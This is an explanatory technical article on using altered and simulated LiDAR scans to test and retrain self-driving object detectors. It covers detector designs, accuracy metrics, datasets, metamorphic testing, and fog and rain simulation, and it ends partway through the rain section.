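# Synthetic LiDAR data for stress-testing and retraining object detectors: methods and evidence on robustness

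## What does a LiDAR object detector see, and how is its accuracy measured?

LiDAR (light detection and ranging) is a sensor that measures distances with laser pulses. Many self-driving cars carry one on the roof, and a program called an object detector searches its output for cars, pedestrians and cyclists. Developers train detectors on recorded scans in which people have drawn a box around each object. Most of these scans come from ordinary traffic in good weather, so they seldom include heavy snow, half-hidden cyclists or failing sensors. Researchers create the missing cases by running a program on a recorded scan, called the seed scan, to hide an object, add snow or delete points. A change that imitates a real disturbance in this way is called a perturbation. The program that applies it is called a transformation operator, and the tester can set how severe the change is. If the detector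 fails on the altered scan, developers often add similar scans to the training data and retrain it. The main question about the method is whether this retraining helps only on altered scans or also in real snow, in new places and with other sensors.

### From laser pulses to points

A LiDAR sends out a short pulse of light and times the echo. The light covers the distance twice, so the range is r = ct/2, where c is the speed of light and t is the delay. An echo from a car 30 m away arrives after 200 nanoseconds. A timing error of one nanosecond would change the measured range by 15 cm, and the sensors on research cars are typically accurate to 2 or 3 cm.

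The sensor's design determines the direction of each pulse. A typical roof unit stacks 32, 64 or 128 lasers at fixed vertical angles and spins them through a full circle ten or twenty times a second. Given the range r, the horizontal angle α and the vertical angle θ, the point lies at x = r cos θ cos α, y = r cos θ sin α, z = r sin θ. *Scalability in Perception for Autonomous Driving* (Sun, Kretzschmar and colleagues, 2019), which introduced the Waymo Open dataset, gives the reverse conversion. The dataset stores each scan as a grid, with a row for every vertical angle and a column for every horizontal one. Each cell holds the range and the return strength, which depends partly on how well the surface reflects. A pulse that clips the edge of an object can produce a second echo from whatever is behind it, and Waymo Open keeps the first two echoes of each pulse.

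One full turn of the sensor produces a point cloud, or scan, which is a set of 3D points, each with its return strength. This is the only input to a LiDAR-only detector. It contains no colour and no points from the side of a car facing away from the sensor.

Because the angles between neighbouring beams are fixed, the gaps between points widen with distance. *Beyond the Snowflakes* (Yang and Bos, 2026) lists spacings of roughly 0.17 degrees horizontally and 0.4 degrees vertically for the sensor behind KITTI, the oldest of the standard driving datasets. At 30 m, beams with these spacings land about 8.9 cm apart horizontally and 21 cm apart vertically. A car seen from behind, 1.8 m wide and 1.5 m high, therefore gets about 20 columns and 7 rows of points, or about 145 points in total. At 60 m both gaps double, so the car gets a quarter as many points, about 36. A pedestrian 0.5 m wide and 1.7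 m tall gets about 46 points at 30 m and 11 at 60 m.

These figures assume that every beam aimed at the object produces an echo, but dark or slanted surfaces return too little light, and other objects block some beams. The number of points also depends on the sensor. With a more recent 64-beam model, whose vertical spacing is 0.52 degrees, the same car at 30 m gets about 111 points instead of 145. The differences between whole datasets are larger. Sun and colleagues count an average of 34,000 points per scan in nuScenes, another standard dataset, compared with 120,000 in KITTI and 177,000 in Waymo Open.

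Sparsity strongly predicts which objects a detector misses. Yang and Bos ran five detectors on two sets of snowy scans, then trained a statistical model to predict whether a detector would find a car, based on properties of the car and its surroundings. On one set, the number of points on the car and its distance accounted for about 40 to 50 per cent of the model's weight. On the other, point count alone accounted for about 55 per cent. The amount of falling snow accounted for very little on either set. These results show an association and don't come from a controlled experiment, but the pattern held for all five detectors, which differ considerably in design.

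### From points to boxes

A neural network works best on input with a regular layout, but a point cloud is an unordered list whose length changes from scan to scan. Detectors differ mainly in how they handle this mismatch. They all output a list of boxes, each with a position, size, heading, class (such as "car"), and confidence score.

*Voxel detectors* divide the space around the vehicle into small 3D cells. The network computes a set of numbers (features) from the points in each cell, combines the features of neighbouring cells through layers of 3D convolution, and predicts boxes from the result. Most cells contain no points, and SECOND, a widely used voxel detector, saves time by skipping them.

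*Pillar detectors* divide space only along the ground plane, so each cell is a full-height column. *A Survey of Robust LiDAR-based 3D Object Detection Methods for Autonomous Driving* (Zimmer, Erçelik and colleagues, 2022) describes PointPillars, the detector that others in this family follow. Each point enters as four numbers (its coordinates and return strength), and the program adds five more that place the point relative to the other points in its pillar and to the pillar's centre. A small network condenses each pillar into a fixed-length list of numbers. Together, the pillars form a flat picture of the scene from above, which an ordinary image network can process very fast. PointPillars sometimes confuses pedestrians with other narrow upright objects, such as poles or tree trunks.

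Point-based detectors do not use a grid. PointRCNN, for example, computes features for individual points from their neighbourhoods and, as *CornerPoint3D* (2025) describes it, learns candidate boxes directly from them. This preserves fine detail but, according to *PALIN* (2026), scales poorly to large outdoor scenes.

*Hybrid detectors* combine the two approaches. PV-RCNN uses voxels to process the whole scene and propose boxes. It also samples a small set of key points, gathers the voxel features around each one, and uses these features to correct the position and size of every proposed box.

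### Intersection over union and average precision

To score a detector, an evaluator first decides whether each predicted box matches a labelled one. The usual criterion is intersection over union (IoU), the volume the two boxes share divided by the volume they cover together. Suppose a labelled car is 4 m long, 1.8 m wide and 1.5 m high, and the detector predicts a box of the right size and heading but half a metre too far forward. The boxes share 9.45 cubic metres and together cover 12.15, so the IoU is 0.78. KITTI requires 0.7 for cars and 0.5 for pedestrians and cyclists, so this box passes. If the box were instead 40 cm too far to one side, the IoU would be 0.64 and it would fail. A failed box counts as both a false detection and a missed car.

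Average precision (AP) turns these matches into a single score from 0 to 100. The evaluator ranks all predicted boxes by confidence and goes down the list, keeping track of precision (the share of boxes so far that are correct) and recall (the share of real objects found so far). Let p(r) be the best precision the detector reaches at recall r or higher. Then

AP = 100 × ∫₀¹ p(r) dr,

which is the area under the precision curve.

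Suppose a detector outputs five boxes for a scene with four cars and, in order of confidence, they are right, right, wrong, right and wrong. Precision is 1 up to a recall of 0.5, and 0.75 from there to a recall of 0.75. The detector misses the fourth car, so the last quarter of the recall range adds nothing. AP is 100 × (0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × 0.75), or about 69. If a perturbation hides the third car the detector had found, AP drops to 50. If the detector still finds all three cars but a clump of simulated snow produces a false box with the highest confidence, AP drops to about 48. One confident false alarm can therefore lower AP slightly more than one lost car, and a drop in AP alone does not show which of the two happened.

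Authors report changes in AP in two ways that are easy to confuse. A rise from 50 to 55 is a gain of 5 AP points, the absolute difference, and also a gain of 10 per cent relative to the starting score. A rise from 20 to 22 is 10 per cent too, but only 2 AP points. For a real case, Zimmer and colleagues list PV-RCNN at 81.43 on KITTI cars and PointPillars at 74.31. The gap is about 7 AP points, or nearly 10 per cent. (PointPillars processed 62 scans a second in that comparison and PV-RCNN 13, which is why developers still use the weaker detector.)

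AP scores from different datasets can't be compared directly. *nuScenes* (Caesar, Bankiti and colleagues, 2019) dropped IoU because a small position error can leave a pedestrian's predicted box with no overlap with the labelled one. The benchmark instead accepts a box if its centre is within a set distance of the labelled centre on the ground, and averages the scores for limits of 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 m. A box half a metre off therefore contributes much more to the score than it would under a strict IoU threshold.

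The labels also limit what AP can show. The nuScenes annotators labelled objects with as few as one LiDAR or radar point. When an operator deletes points from such a scan, some labelled objects may have none left. The detector cannot find these objects, but each counts as a miss unless the tester removes its label.

### The recorded datasets

The same few datasets supply nearly all the seed scans, and also the real scans on which a retrained detector has to prove itself.

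| Dataset | LiDAR | Place | Weather |
|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI | 64 beams | Karlsruhe, Germany | Clear |
| nuScenes | 32 beams | Boston and Singapore | Dry and rain, no snow |
| Waymo Open | One mid-range and four short-range units | San Francisco, Phoenix and Mountain View, USA | Dry and rain, no snow |
| STF (Seeing Through Fog) | 64 beams and 32 beams | Germany, Sweden, Denmark, Finland | Clear, fog, rain, snow |
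| CADC | 32 beams | Waterloo, Canada | Winter, with varying snowfall |
| WADS-3D | 64 beams | Upper Peninsula of Michigan, USA | Heavy snow |
| Boreas | 128 beams | Toronto, Canada | Sun, rain and snow, but boxes only for sunny drives |
| V2V4Real | 32 beams on each of two cars | Columbus, Ohio, USA | – |
| V2X-Real | 128 beams on two cars, 128 and 64 on two roadside units | Los Angeles, USA | – |

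Labelled scans in bad weather are scarce. STF covers the widest range of weather. For *Seeing Through Fog Without Seeing Fog*, Bijelic, Gruber and colleagues (2019) drove 10,000 km in northern Europe and collected about 5,500 labelled clear scenes, 1,000 in light fog, 1,000 in dense fog and 4,000 in snow or rain. They considered the bad-weather scenes too few to train on and used them only for testing. CADC contains 7,000 labelled scans, but many closely resemble one another because they were recorded on three days over some 20 km of driving (Pitropov, Garcia and colleagues, 2020, *Canadian Adverse Driving Conditions Dataset*). WADS-3D adds boxes to recordings from *DSOR* (Kurup and Bos, 2021), which describes the weather as severe enough to change how an experienced driver drives. Only cars have boxes, so the dataset cannot support any conclusion about pedestrians.

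*Boreas* (Burnett, Yoon and colleagues, 2022) covers the same route driven repeatedly over a whole year, but all 326,180 of its boxes come from sunny days. AP therefore cannot be calculated for the snowy drives without further labelling.

The last two datasets in the table, *V2V4Real* (Xu, Xia and colleagues, 2023) and *V2X-Real* (Xiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), are for cooperative perception, in which a vehicle combines its own scan with data from other vehicles or from roadside units. Both teams sought variety in road layout and in the relative positions of the vehicles, and the table gives no weather for either dataset. A second viewpoint directly reduces sparsity. Xu and colleagues found that points per object fell steeply with distance when one car scanned alone, but stayed high even at 100 m when they added the other car's scan.

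No two rows of the table differ only in weather. CADC has snow, but it was also recorded with a sensor that has half as many beams as KITTI's, and it shows Canadian roads and cars. Researchers call any such difference between training and test data a domain shift. If a detector trained on KITTI has a lower AP on CADC, the drop reflects all of these differences together, so it doesn't show how much the snow contributed.

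### What a transformed scan is for

Testers can use a transformed scan as a *test case* by running the detector on it and looking for errors. In *Generating Realistic Test Scenes for V2X Communication Systems*, for example, Guo (2025) inserts cars from a library of 3,483 digital models into the test scans of V2V4Real and V2X-Real. To spot errors without drawing new labels, testers can use a metamorphic relation, a rule for how the output should change when the input changes in a known way. Developers can also use the scan as a *training example* for the detector. Researchers can also use it as a *benchmark item*, part of a fixed set of scans with many perturbations at several severities, so that they can compare detectors under identical conditions. One such benchmark, by Dong and colleagues, covers 27 kinds of perturbation.

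These uses can interfere with each other. If the same snow operator produces both the training examples and the benchmark items, a detector may improve on the benchmark by learning patterns specific to that operator, such as how it scatters flakes, without improving in real snow. Only labelled recordings of the real condition can show whether the detector has improved there, and few of these exist (see the table above).

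Attacks differ from natural disturbances such as snow because an attacker searches for the change that will most degrade a particular detector, often with full access to its internal calculations. Chandorkar, Krink and colleagues (2026), in *Comprehensive Robustness Analysis of LiDAR-based 3D Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*, tested four detectors against such attacks. One group of attacks adds, deletes or shifts points to lower the detector's confidence as far as possible. On nuScenes cars, shifting points cut the AP of CenterPoint, a voxel detector, by 65.5 per cent of its starting value, compared with 15.1 per cent for deleting points and 3.9 per cent for adding them.

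Such results do not reliably predict performance in bad weather, and a developer who chose a detector for a snowy city by its resistance to attack could easily choose the wrong one. Chandorkar and colleagues found voxel detectors more vulnerable than pillar detectors to shifted points, but when Yang and Bos tested detectors on real snow, the voxel detector SECOND did best, ahead of PointPillars. Yang and Bos suggest that pooling the points within a cell filters out scattered noise. The findings do not contradict each other, because the two studies used different detectors and data, and Chandorkar and colleagues expected their shifting attack to hit voxel detectors hardest.

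## How can an altered traffic scene reveal an error without new labels?

Drawing 3D boxes around every object in a scan is slow, so a tester who creates ten thousand altered scans can rarely label them all. Without labels, the tester has nothing to compare the detector's output with. Software engineers call this the oracle problem, where an oracle is any means of deciding whether an output is right. Metamorphic testing addresses it by comparing the detector's outputs before and after a known change. The tester runs the detector on the seed scan, alters the scan, runs the detector again and checks whether the output changed as it should.

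*Evaluating the Robustness of LiDAR-based 3D Obstacles Detection* (Pham, Yang and Yang, 2024) mentions an early use of this idea on LiDAR data. Zhou and Sun tested Apollo, Baidu's driving software, by scattering extra points outside the road area where it looks for obstacles. Such points could be dust or sensor noise, and they should not stop Apollo from detecting anything on the road. Apollo found fewer obstacles than before in 27 of 1,000 scans with 10 extra points, in 121 with 100 points, and in 335 with 1,000 points. A normal scan from the same sensor holds more than 100,000 points. Zhou and Sun compared only the number of obstacles, so they would have missed an error in which one car vanished and a false one appeared elsewhere. Baidu's engineers confirmed the error and suggested further training on altered scans.

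### Writing the relation down

The metamorphic relation depends on what the operator does to the objects in the scene. Let D(s) be the set of boxes that the detector outputs for a seed scan s. Some operators, such as slight sensor noise, leave every object where it was. For a label-preserving operator T of this kind, the relation is

D(T(s)) ≈ D(s).

If the operator inserts an object o with the true box b, the output should gain that box and otherwise stay the same:

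D(insert(s, o)) ≈ D(s) ∪ {b}.

If the operator deletes the object, the output should lose the box:

D(delete(s, o)) ≈ D(s) \ {b}.

*MultiTest* (Gao, Ma and colleagues, 2024) uses the insertion relation to test detectors that combine a camera with LiDAR, and Guo uses both insertion and deletion.

These relations allow small differences between the two sides, because a neural network's output shifts slightly whenever its input changes. Requiring identical boxes would record a failure on almost every scan. Gao and colleagues use a tolerance based on AP, following work on camera images such as *Metamorphic Testing for Object Detection Systems* (2019). The tester treats the right-hand side of the relation as ground truth and calculates the AP of the new output against it. AP stays high if the boxes have only shifted slightly, because they still match, but falls if the detector no longer finds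 a car.

The tolerance can also hide errors. Gao and colleagues accept a box if its IoU exceeds 0.5. For a car 4 m long and 1.8 m wide, a drift of 5 cm along the road is negligible and gives an IoU of 0.98. But the box still passes if it is 1.3 m too far forward, or almost 60 cm too far to one side. On a narrow road, a sideways error of 60 cm can determine whether an oncoming car appears to be in its own lane.

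Another weakness of comparing a detector with itself is that the test passes if the detector misses the same car in both scans, because the relation measures only consistency. Most seed scans come from labelled datasets, however, so testers can replace D(s) with the original human labels and update them by program. They can then find errors that both scans share without drawing new boxes by hand. Woodlief, Elbaum and Sullivan (2022) do this for camera images, altering an existing test image and its labels together. Gao and colleagues start from KITTI's labels and add one box for each car they insert.

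Label-preserving changes give the cleanest tests because there is little doubt about the correct answer. Pham and colleagues moved points by no more than 2 cm. The makers of two common sensors quote accuracies of 3 and 5 cm, so no annotator would redraw a box after such a change. Yet the number of obstacles that the detectors found changed by 17.5 per cent in the worst case. Some of these detectors therefore react to differences smaller than the sensor can reliably measure, although a changed count does not show whether a detector lost real cars or dropped false ones.

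### Inserting a car

Insertion adds new objects and creates new occlusions, but it is easy to get wrong. A car that hovers above the road or overlaps a wall may cause many detector errors that would never occur in real traffic. In *TauLiM*, Ju, Liu and colleagues (2022) built an early insertion tool for LiDAR scans that included a module to filter the coordinates. The tool by Gao and colleagues also simulates the sensor.

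Their program first looks for a free place on the road. A neural network picks out the points on the road surface, and the program joins them into a mesh. Some earlier tools instead fitted a flat plane to the ground, which can include pavements and median strips. The program then samples a position and heading on the mesh, places the new car's box there, and rejects the spot if the box overlaps anything already in the scan. *LiDAR-EDIT* (2024) has the user choose the position and heading. Its program then finds the nearest ground point and sets the object's lowest point at that height.

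Next, the program works out which points the sensor would have recorded on the new car. Gao and colleagues took their cars from ShapeNet, a public library of 3D models, and removed damaged files and unusual vehicles such as racing cars, which left 1,674 models. A virtual LiDAR with the same beam angles as the real one casts rays from the sensor's position, and the program adds the first point where each ray hits the car's surface to the scan. This method, called ray casting, automatically produces the right density of points, because fewer rays hit a more distant car. The program then deletes a small share of the points at random, to imitate echoes too weak to register, and adds Gaussian noise to imitate measurement error.

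Copying a car's points from another scan is quicker. But the copied points keep the spacing they had at their original distance, and they cover only the sides that faced the sensor in that scan. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for LiDAR-based 3D Object Detection* (2022), which inserts unfamiliar objects into scans, avoids the spacing problem by keeping each object at its original distance and changing only its direction from the sensor. *LiDAR-EDIT* fills in the missing sides of a recorded object, then resamples it to fit the scan pattern at its new position.

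The new car must also block the rays that once passed through its space, so the program removes every background point behind it. This leaves an empty wedge that widens with distance. A car 1.8 m wide at 10 m clears a strip 3.6 m wide at 20 m and 5.4 m wide at 30 m. If an existing object stands in front of the new one, Guo's program removes the hidden part of the new object.

*Out-of-Distribution Detection for LiDAR-based 3D Object Detection* leaves out these shadows on the grounds that detectors already meet similar insertions during training, where developers routinely paste extra labelled objects into scans. This makes it reasonable to expect that a missing shadow won't confuse the detector, but it gives less reason to trust the scene, since the background behind the object remains visible when it should be hidden. The routine pasting may also do some harm. According to *Real-Aug* (2023),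 it creates many point patterns that no LiDAR would record, and in that paper's sample scenes, a detector trained with more realistic placement produced fewer false boxes.

Finally, the program updates the labels. It adds the new car's box and calculates how much of each existing object is now hidden. If more than 90 per cent of an object is hidden, Gao and colleagues relabel it "DontCare", and the evaluation skips it.

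### Deleting, turning and hiding objects

To delete a car realistically, a program must remove the points inside its box and fill its shadow, the gap in the road points where the car blocked the LiDAR's rays. Otherwise, the road would have a gap with nothing in front of it to cause it. Guo's program fills the gap with the same virtual LiDAR. It rebuilds the road surface from the visible road points and casts rays onto the part that the car hid. If the gap overlaps another object's labelled box, the program places a model of the same size there and casts rays at that as well.

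The altered scene has to be a possible street, not the real one. A pedestrian who was completely hidden behind a deleted van, and so never labeled, will be missing from the new scene, but this does no harm in a test. A bigger concern is that the partly hidden car behind the van has been replaced by a stock model. If the detector misses it, the cause may be the clearer view, which the test was meant to examine, or the stock model's shape.

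Turning a recorded car raises the same difficulty, because the LiDAR measured only the sides that faced it. Rotating the recorded points by 30 degrees would expose part of the car that has no points. Guo's rotation operator therefore deletes the car and inserts a model with its heading changed by 5 to 30 degrees, which is small enough to keep the direction of travel plausible. The operators for moving and resizing objects work the same way, and resizing changes each dimension by at most 10 per cent.

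A tester can partly hide an object by inserting another one between it and the sensor. Severity is the share of the object that is concealed, but the same share can leave very different numbers of points. The car in the earlier example had about 145 points at 30 m. With 90 per cent of them removed, it has about 15, as many as an unobstructed car at 95 m. At 60 m, the same car starts with 36 points and keeps only 4. Both cases are right at the limit if the evaluation allows up to 90 per cent concealment, although the first car is difficult to detect and the second may be impossible. It would be useful to set a minimum number of remaining points as well as a percentage limit.

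### What the tools found

*LiRTest* (2022) was among the first tools to apply metamorphic testing to LiDAR detectors. It alters recorded scans with simulated weather and with geometric changes such as moving objects. *MetaLiDAR* (2024) defines three object-level metamorphic relations, each with its own transformation module. Its tests of five detectors produced 181,547 inconsistent behaviours. Both tools also supply scans for retraining, but the effect of retraining on them is a separate question.

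Christian, Woodlief and Elbaum (2023) extended the approach of altering inputs and labels together from cameras to LiDAR. Their changes are semantic, meaning that they alter something recognisable in the scene rather than just scattered points, and each must meet conditions that keep the scan realistic. They generated more than 50,000 test inputs for five LiDAR perception systems. The tests exposed errors that could have had real consequences on the road, and few of the reported failures were false alarms. The low rate of false alarms is the more important result, because any program can make a detector fail by corrupting its input badly enough, and developers will soon stop reading the reports if most of the failures are artefacts.

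Researchers chose the alterations in these tools according to what they could simulate. In *Safety-Critical Oracles for Metamorphic Testing of Deep Learning LiDAR Point Cloud*, Speth, Trien and colleagues (2025) instead interviewed industry experts about defects and derived seven transformations from their answers, so that a developer can trace each test back to a known problem when arguing that a vehicle is safe. They ran half a million tests on five detection systems and two datasets.

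*Diverse Sequential Metamorphic Testing of Autonomous Driving* (Liu, Luu and colleagues, 2025) checks sequences of relations across several inputs instead of a single pair. *AutoMT* (2025) uses language models to extract the relations, and the resulting tests detected up to 20.55 per cent more behavioural violations than the best baseline, a set of relations written by experts. Those tests concern a whole driving system, whose rules of behaviour are easier to put into words. For a LiDAR detector, the relation is usually one line long, and the hard part is altering the scan so that the relation holds.

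### When the changed output is correct

All of these tests assume that the program made the intended change and no others. *How Multi-Modal LLMs Reshape Visual Deep Learning Testing?* (2024) identifies three ways this can go wrong for images. If the intended change did not happen, the tester may wrongly conclude that the system copes with it. If the program also changed something else, the tester may report a fault where there is none. Even when the program makes only the intended change, it can produce an image that could not occur in reality.

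Inserting objects into LiDAR scans often causes false error reports, because every new object hides something. Suppose a program puts a truck 2.5 m wide on the road 10 m ahead. At 20 m, its shadow is 5 m wide, enough to hide a car completely. If the detector found a car there in the seed scan and now does not, the result violates the insertion relation as written above. But the detector has made no mistake, since the altered scan contains no points from the car.

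Fog can have the same effect without adding any object. As simulated fog gets denser, the echoes from a distant car become too weak to register, until the operator has removed every point on it. The label still describes the street correctly, but the detector has no points from which to find the car. Whether a perturbation preserves labels therefore depends on its severity, the object's distance and how many points the object originally had. For instance, Pham and colleagues imitate a change of paint from white to black by removing 60 per cent of an object's points. A car at 30 m would still have about 58 points, but a pedestrian at 60 m would drop from 11 to 4 or 5.

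Testers have several ways to filter out such cases. The simplest is to count the points inside each labelled box after the alteration and exclude boxes that are empty or nearly so. Gao and colleagues' "DontCare" rule does something similar for objects behind an inserted car. For whole driving systems, *Constrained Co-evolutionary Metamorphic Differential Testing for Autonomous Systems with an Interpretability Approach* (2025) describes work by Han and Zhou, who used metamorphic relations to pick out genuine faults among automatically generated scenarios.

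Guo uses a detector as the filter. After altering an object, the program checks whether a detector can find it in any single vehicle's scan. If not, the program discards the scene and tries again. This makes sense for Guo's purpose, which is to test whether a system makes good use of several vehicles' scans when at least one of them is sufficient. It would be a poor choice for testing one vehicle's detector, because it would remove both the botched insertions and every realistic car that the detector missed, and those misses are the failures the tester is looking for.

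Filtering matters even more if developers later use the altered scans for training. A box label without points asks the detector to predict a car from nothing. To see the effect, suppose that a share q of all places that look equally empty carry a car label. With the ordinary log loss, the average penalty for a predicted confidence p is

−q log p − (1 − q) log(1 − p),

which is smallest when p = q. If nearly all empty places are truly empty, q is close to zero and the detector stays quiet. But if a fog operator erases many cars and leaves their labels in place, q rises at the positions where cars usually drive. The detector then gains by predicting cars on empty road, and a vehicle that acts on such predictions may brake for nothing.

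Deleting labels too readily causes the opposite error. If five points remain on a car and a developer removes its box, the training data present those points as background, and the detector learns to ignore cars with few points. In doubtful cases, it is safer to leave the area out of the loss so that predictions there don't affect training.

### Why a count of failures is not a failure rate

A failure total such as 181,547 grows as testers add seed scans, operators and detectors, so a large total doesn't necessarily mean that a detector fails constantly. If twenty different alterations each make a detector miss the same distant car, the tester can record twenty failures for what may be a single weakness. Dividing by the number of tests would help, but it would give the failure rate only for those tests.

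The tests are also not a random sample of traffic, because many tools search for difficult scenes to find as many errors as possible in limited time. *Metamorphic Testing for Object Detection Systems* reported that inserting objects close to existing ones in camera images tends to trigger errors. Gao and colleagues automate the search with a score that combines missed objects, false detections and badly placed boxes, weighted 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25. Missed objects count for more when they are closer. With a maximum range of 100 m, missing a car at 10 m contributes 0.9 to the missed-object part of the score, and missing one at 60 m contributes 0.4. The program tries up to five positions for each inserted car and keeps an insertion only if it raises the score.

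The search has a large effect on the results. Gao and colleagues started from 200 recorded scenes and tested systems that draw boxes in the camera image and systems that draw them in 3D. On one task, the average number of missed objects per system rose from 72 with random insertion to 108 with guided insertion, and the drop in AP grew from 9 to 23 points. On the other, the average rose from 56 to 80 and the drop in AP grew from 11 to 18 points. Both procedures used the same detectors, so the difference comes entirely from how the program chose its scenes.

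Some failures are also more dangerous than others for a moving vehicle. Speth and colleagues judged their half a million tests by two criteria. About 48,000 tests, or nearly 10 per cent, failed the usual IoU criterion. The second criterion counted only tests in which the alteration shifted another road user's predicted box out of the lane that the vehicle expected to follow, which is dangerous because the vehicle may no longer brake for something directly ahead. Only 342 tests, about 0.07 per cent, failed this criterion, which is few enough for engineers to examine by hand, unlike the 48,000.

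The smaller number is an incomplete count of dangerous errors because it covers only one kind of mistake. Speth and colleagues also define a criterion for boxes that shift into the vehicle's lane, which could cause needless braking. Still, the gap between the two numbers is so wide that an IoU failure alone is clearly a poor indicator of danger.

A driving system can also compensate for detector errors. A car missed in one scan may be detected in the next, a fraction of a second later. Pham and colleagues fed altered detections to trajectory predictors, which forecast where other road users will go, and found that the predictors coped with most of the perturbations, though some very small ones changed the forecasts considerably. Testing the detector alone can therefore exaggerate a problem that later stages would correct, and it can't show which errors those stages will fail to correct.

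To estimate how often a detector fails on the road, a developer would also need to know how often each condition occurs. If k stands for a condition, such as heavy snow or a half-hidden cyclist, then

P(failure) = Σₖ P(k) × P(failure | k).

Metamorphic tests can at best estimate the last factor, and only for a simulated version of the condition. In *How Do We Fail?*, Delecki, Itkina and colleagues (2022) use reinforcement learning, a form of trial-and-error training, to search for likely failures of LiDAR perception in bad weather. Such a search needs a model of how probable each disturbance is. If that model is wrong, a failure ranked as likely may be rare on the road.

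## How are rain, fog, snow and smoke added to a clear scan?

Fog, rain and snow can change every beam in a scan, because each pulse crosses the same air twice, out to an object and back, whereas inserting a car changes only the beams that hit the car or pass through its shadow. Real recordings of such weather are scarce, so researchers calculate what the sensor would have measured. *A Data Efficiency Study of Synthetic Fog for Object Detection* (2026) finds no established standard for this even for fog alone, and sorts the existing methods into physical, probabilistic and learned ones. The physical methods all start from two effects, attenuation and backscatter.

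### Attenuation and backscatter

Droplets and flakes absorb part of a laser pulse and scatter part of it out of the beam. This loss is attenuation. In uniform fog, every metre removes the same share of the light that is left, so the fraction that survives a one-way trip of R metres is exp(−aR), where a is the attenuation coefficient. An echo makes the trip twice:

surviving fraction = exp(−2aR).

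Weather reports give visibility, V, rather than a. V is roughly the distance over which light drops to 5 per cent of its strength, and exp(−3) is about 0.05, so a is about 3/V. Hahner, Sakaridis and colleagues (2021), in *Fog Simulation on Real LiDAR Point Clouds for 3D Object Detection*, use pairs of values that follow this rule, such as 0.06 per metre for a visibility of 50 m.

For a visibility of 200 m, a is 0.015 per metre. A car at 50 m then returns exp(−1.5), or 22 per cent, of its clear-weather echo, and a car at 100 m returns exp(−3), or 5 per cent. Halving the visibility to 100 m squares these fractions, to 5 per cent at 50 m and 0.25 per cent at 100 m. Even without fog, the echo weakens with the square of the range, so the car at 100 m starts with a quarter of the echo of the car at 50 m, and fog then removes a larger share of it.

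Backscatter is light that droplets or flakes reflect back to the sensor, creating an echo where there is no object. If the sensor reports only the strongest echo of each pulse, and the echo from fog is stronger than the echo from a car, that pulse produces a false point in the fog and no point on the car.

### Two opposite simplifications of fog

The fog program by Hahner and colleagues goes through a recorded scan point by point. For a point at range R₀, it multiplies the return strength by exp(−2aR₀). It then calculates the echo from the fog in front of the object. A thin slice of fog at distance r contributes in proportion to

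b · exp(−2ar) · ξ(r) / r²,

where b is the backscatter coefficient, which the program sets to 0.046/V, and ξ(r) is the share of the lit area that the receiver can see. A pulse lasts long enough for the echoes of neighbouring slices to overlap, so the program adds them up numerically and looks for the highest value along the beam.

If the object's weakened echo is still stronger than the fog echo, the point stays where it was, with a lower return strength. Otherwise the program moves the point to the peak of the fog echo and multiplies the new distance by a random factor between 0.5 and 2. Without the random factor, all the false points would lie on a circle around the sensor.

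This reproduces a pattern in real fog. In one recorded scene with a hill on the left of the road and open space on the right, false points appeared almost only on the right. The hill's echo was stronger than the fog's, whereas on the right the fog's echo was the strongest. But the program can only move points that are already in the seed scan. A beam that went into the sky and returned nothing in clear weather stays empty in the simulation, although real fog could well produce an echo there. The rain and snow programs described below have the same gap because they also loop over recorded points.

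*Lidar Light Scattering Augmentation (LISA)*, by Kilic, Hegde and colleagues (2021), simulates fog by calculating attenuation from droplet sizes with Mie theory, the exact solution for light scattered by a sphere. The program deletes points whose echo has become too weak and adds some noise to the range of the rest. It creates no false points, so a tester who uses only LISA will miss the clutter close to the vehicle. The program by Hahner and colleagues moves points but never deletes any, so a tester who relies on it alone will miss the echoes that vanish.

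To decide when an echo is too weak, Kilic and colleagues use the maximum range on the sensor's data sheet, R_max. With ρ as the reflectivity of the surface, the program deletes a point if

ρ · exp(−2aR) / R² < 0.9 / R_max².

In clear air, a LiDAR with a maximum range of 120 m can just detect a surface with a reflectivity of 0.9 at 120 m, and one with a reflectivity of 0.1 at 40 m. Fog with a visibility of 200 m shortens these limits to about 54 m and 27 m. The bright surface loses more than half of its range and the dark one about a third, because the bright surface's clear-air limit is farther away and the light has to pass through more fog to reach it.

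The threshold can delete points that the real sensor detected, even with no simulated fog or rain. The program takes the recorded return strength as the reflectivity, so it deletes a point with a strength of 0.1 at 50 m even when a is zero. Running the program once without fog or rain would show how many points the threshold removes by itself.

Both programs improve on the earlier fog model that Bijelic and colleagues fitted to measurements in a 30 m fog chamber. Kilic and colleagues point out that this model adds the sensor's gain to the echo when it should multiply the two. With a high enough gain, a beam with no echo would still count as a detection.

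Visibility alone also does not account for droplet size, which affects how much light the fog sends back. *Effect of Fog Particle Size Distribution on 3D Object Detection* (2024) calculates backscatter using Mie theory instead of the visibility formula. This produced more false points, and detection accuracy for cars dropped by about 10 per cent in strong advection fog (which forms when moist air moves over a cold surface). In moderate fog the two methods gave comparable values, though the visibility formula still overestimated detection.

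### Rain, with the large drops placed one by one

An average works for fog because its droplets are tiny and extremely numerous. In rain, a single drop close to the sensor can return more light than a distant car. Kilic and colleagues therefore calculate rain's attenuation as an average over all drop sizes, but place drops wider than 0.05 mm individually in the beam.

The beam widens by about 3 mm per metre, so it is 15 mm across at 5 m and 150 mm across at 50 m. The program places the drops at random, with more of them further out, where the wider beam passes through more air. Each drop intercepts a share of the beam equal to (D/w)², where D is the drop's diameter and w is the beam's width at that distance. A water drop reflects only about 2 per cent of the light that hits it head-on.

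Because the beam width w grows with distance, a drop's echo falls with the fourth power of the range, while the echo from a car, which fills the whole beam, falls only with the square. If the car is at 50 m with a reflectivity of 0.1, and attenuation is ignored, a 2 mm raindrop returns a stronger echo than the car only within about 4 m of the sensor. A snowflake of the same size with a reflectivity of 0.9 does so out to 10 m. Simulated rain therefore produces false points close to the vehicle, and snow produces more of them.

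The program finds the drop with the strongest echo and compares that echo with the object's. If both echoes are below the threshold, it deletes the point. If the drop's echo is stronger, it moves the point to the drop. Otherwise it keeps the point, but weakens the return and adds a small random error to the range. The typical size of this error is 9 cm divided by the square root of twice the signal-to-noise ratio, so it grows from 0.6 cm at a ratio of 100 to 6.4 cm at a ratio of 1.

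Rain weakens pulses much less than fog. Kilic and colleagues check their calculation against a formula from measurements,

a = 1.45 × (rain rate in mm/h)^0.64,

which predicts measured values to within 25 per cent. The result is in decibels per kilometre, and it has to be divided by 4,343 before it goes into the exponential. At 10 mm/h, a is then about 0.0015 per metre, and 86 per cent of the echo survives from a car at 50 m, compared with 22 per cent in the fog above.

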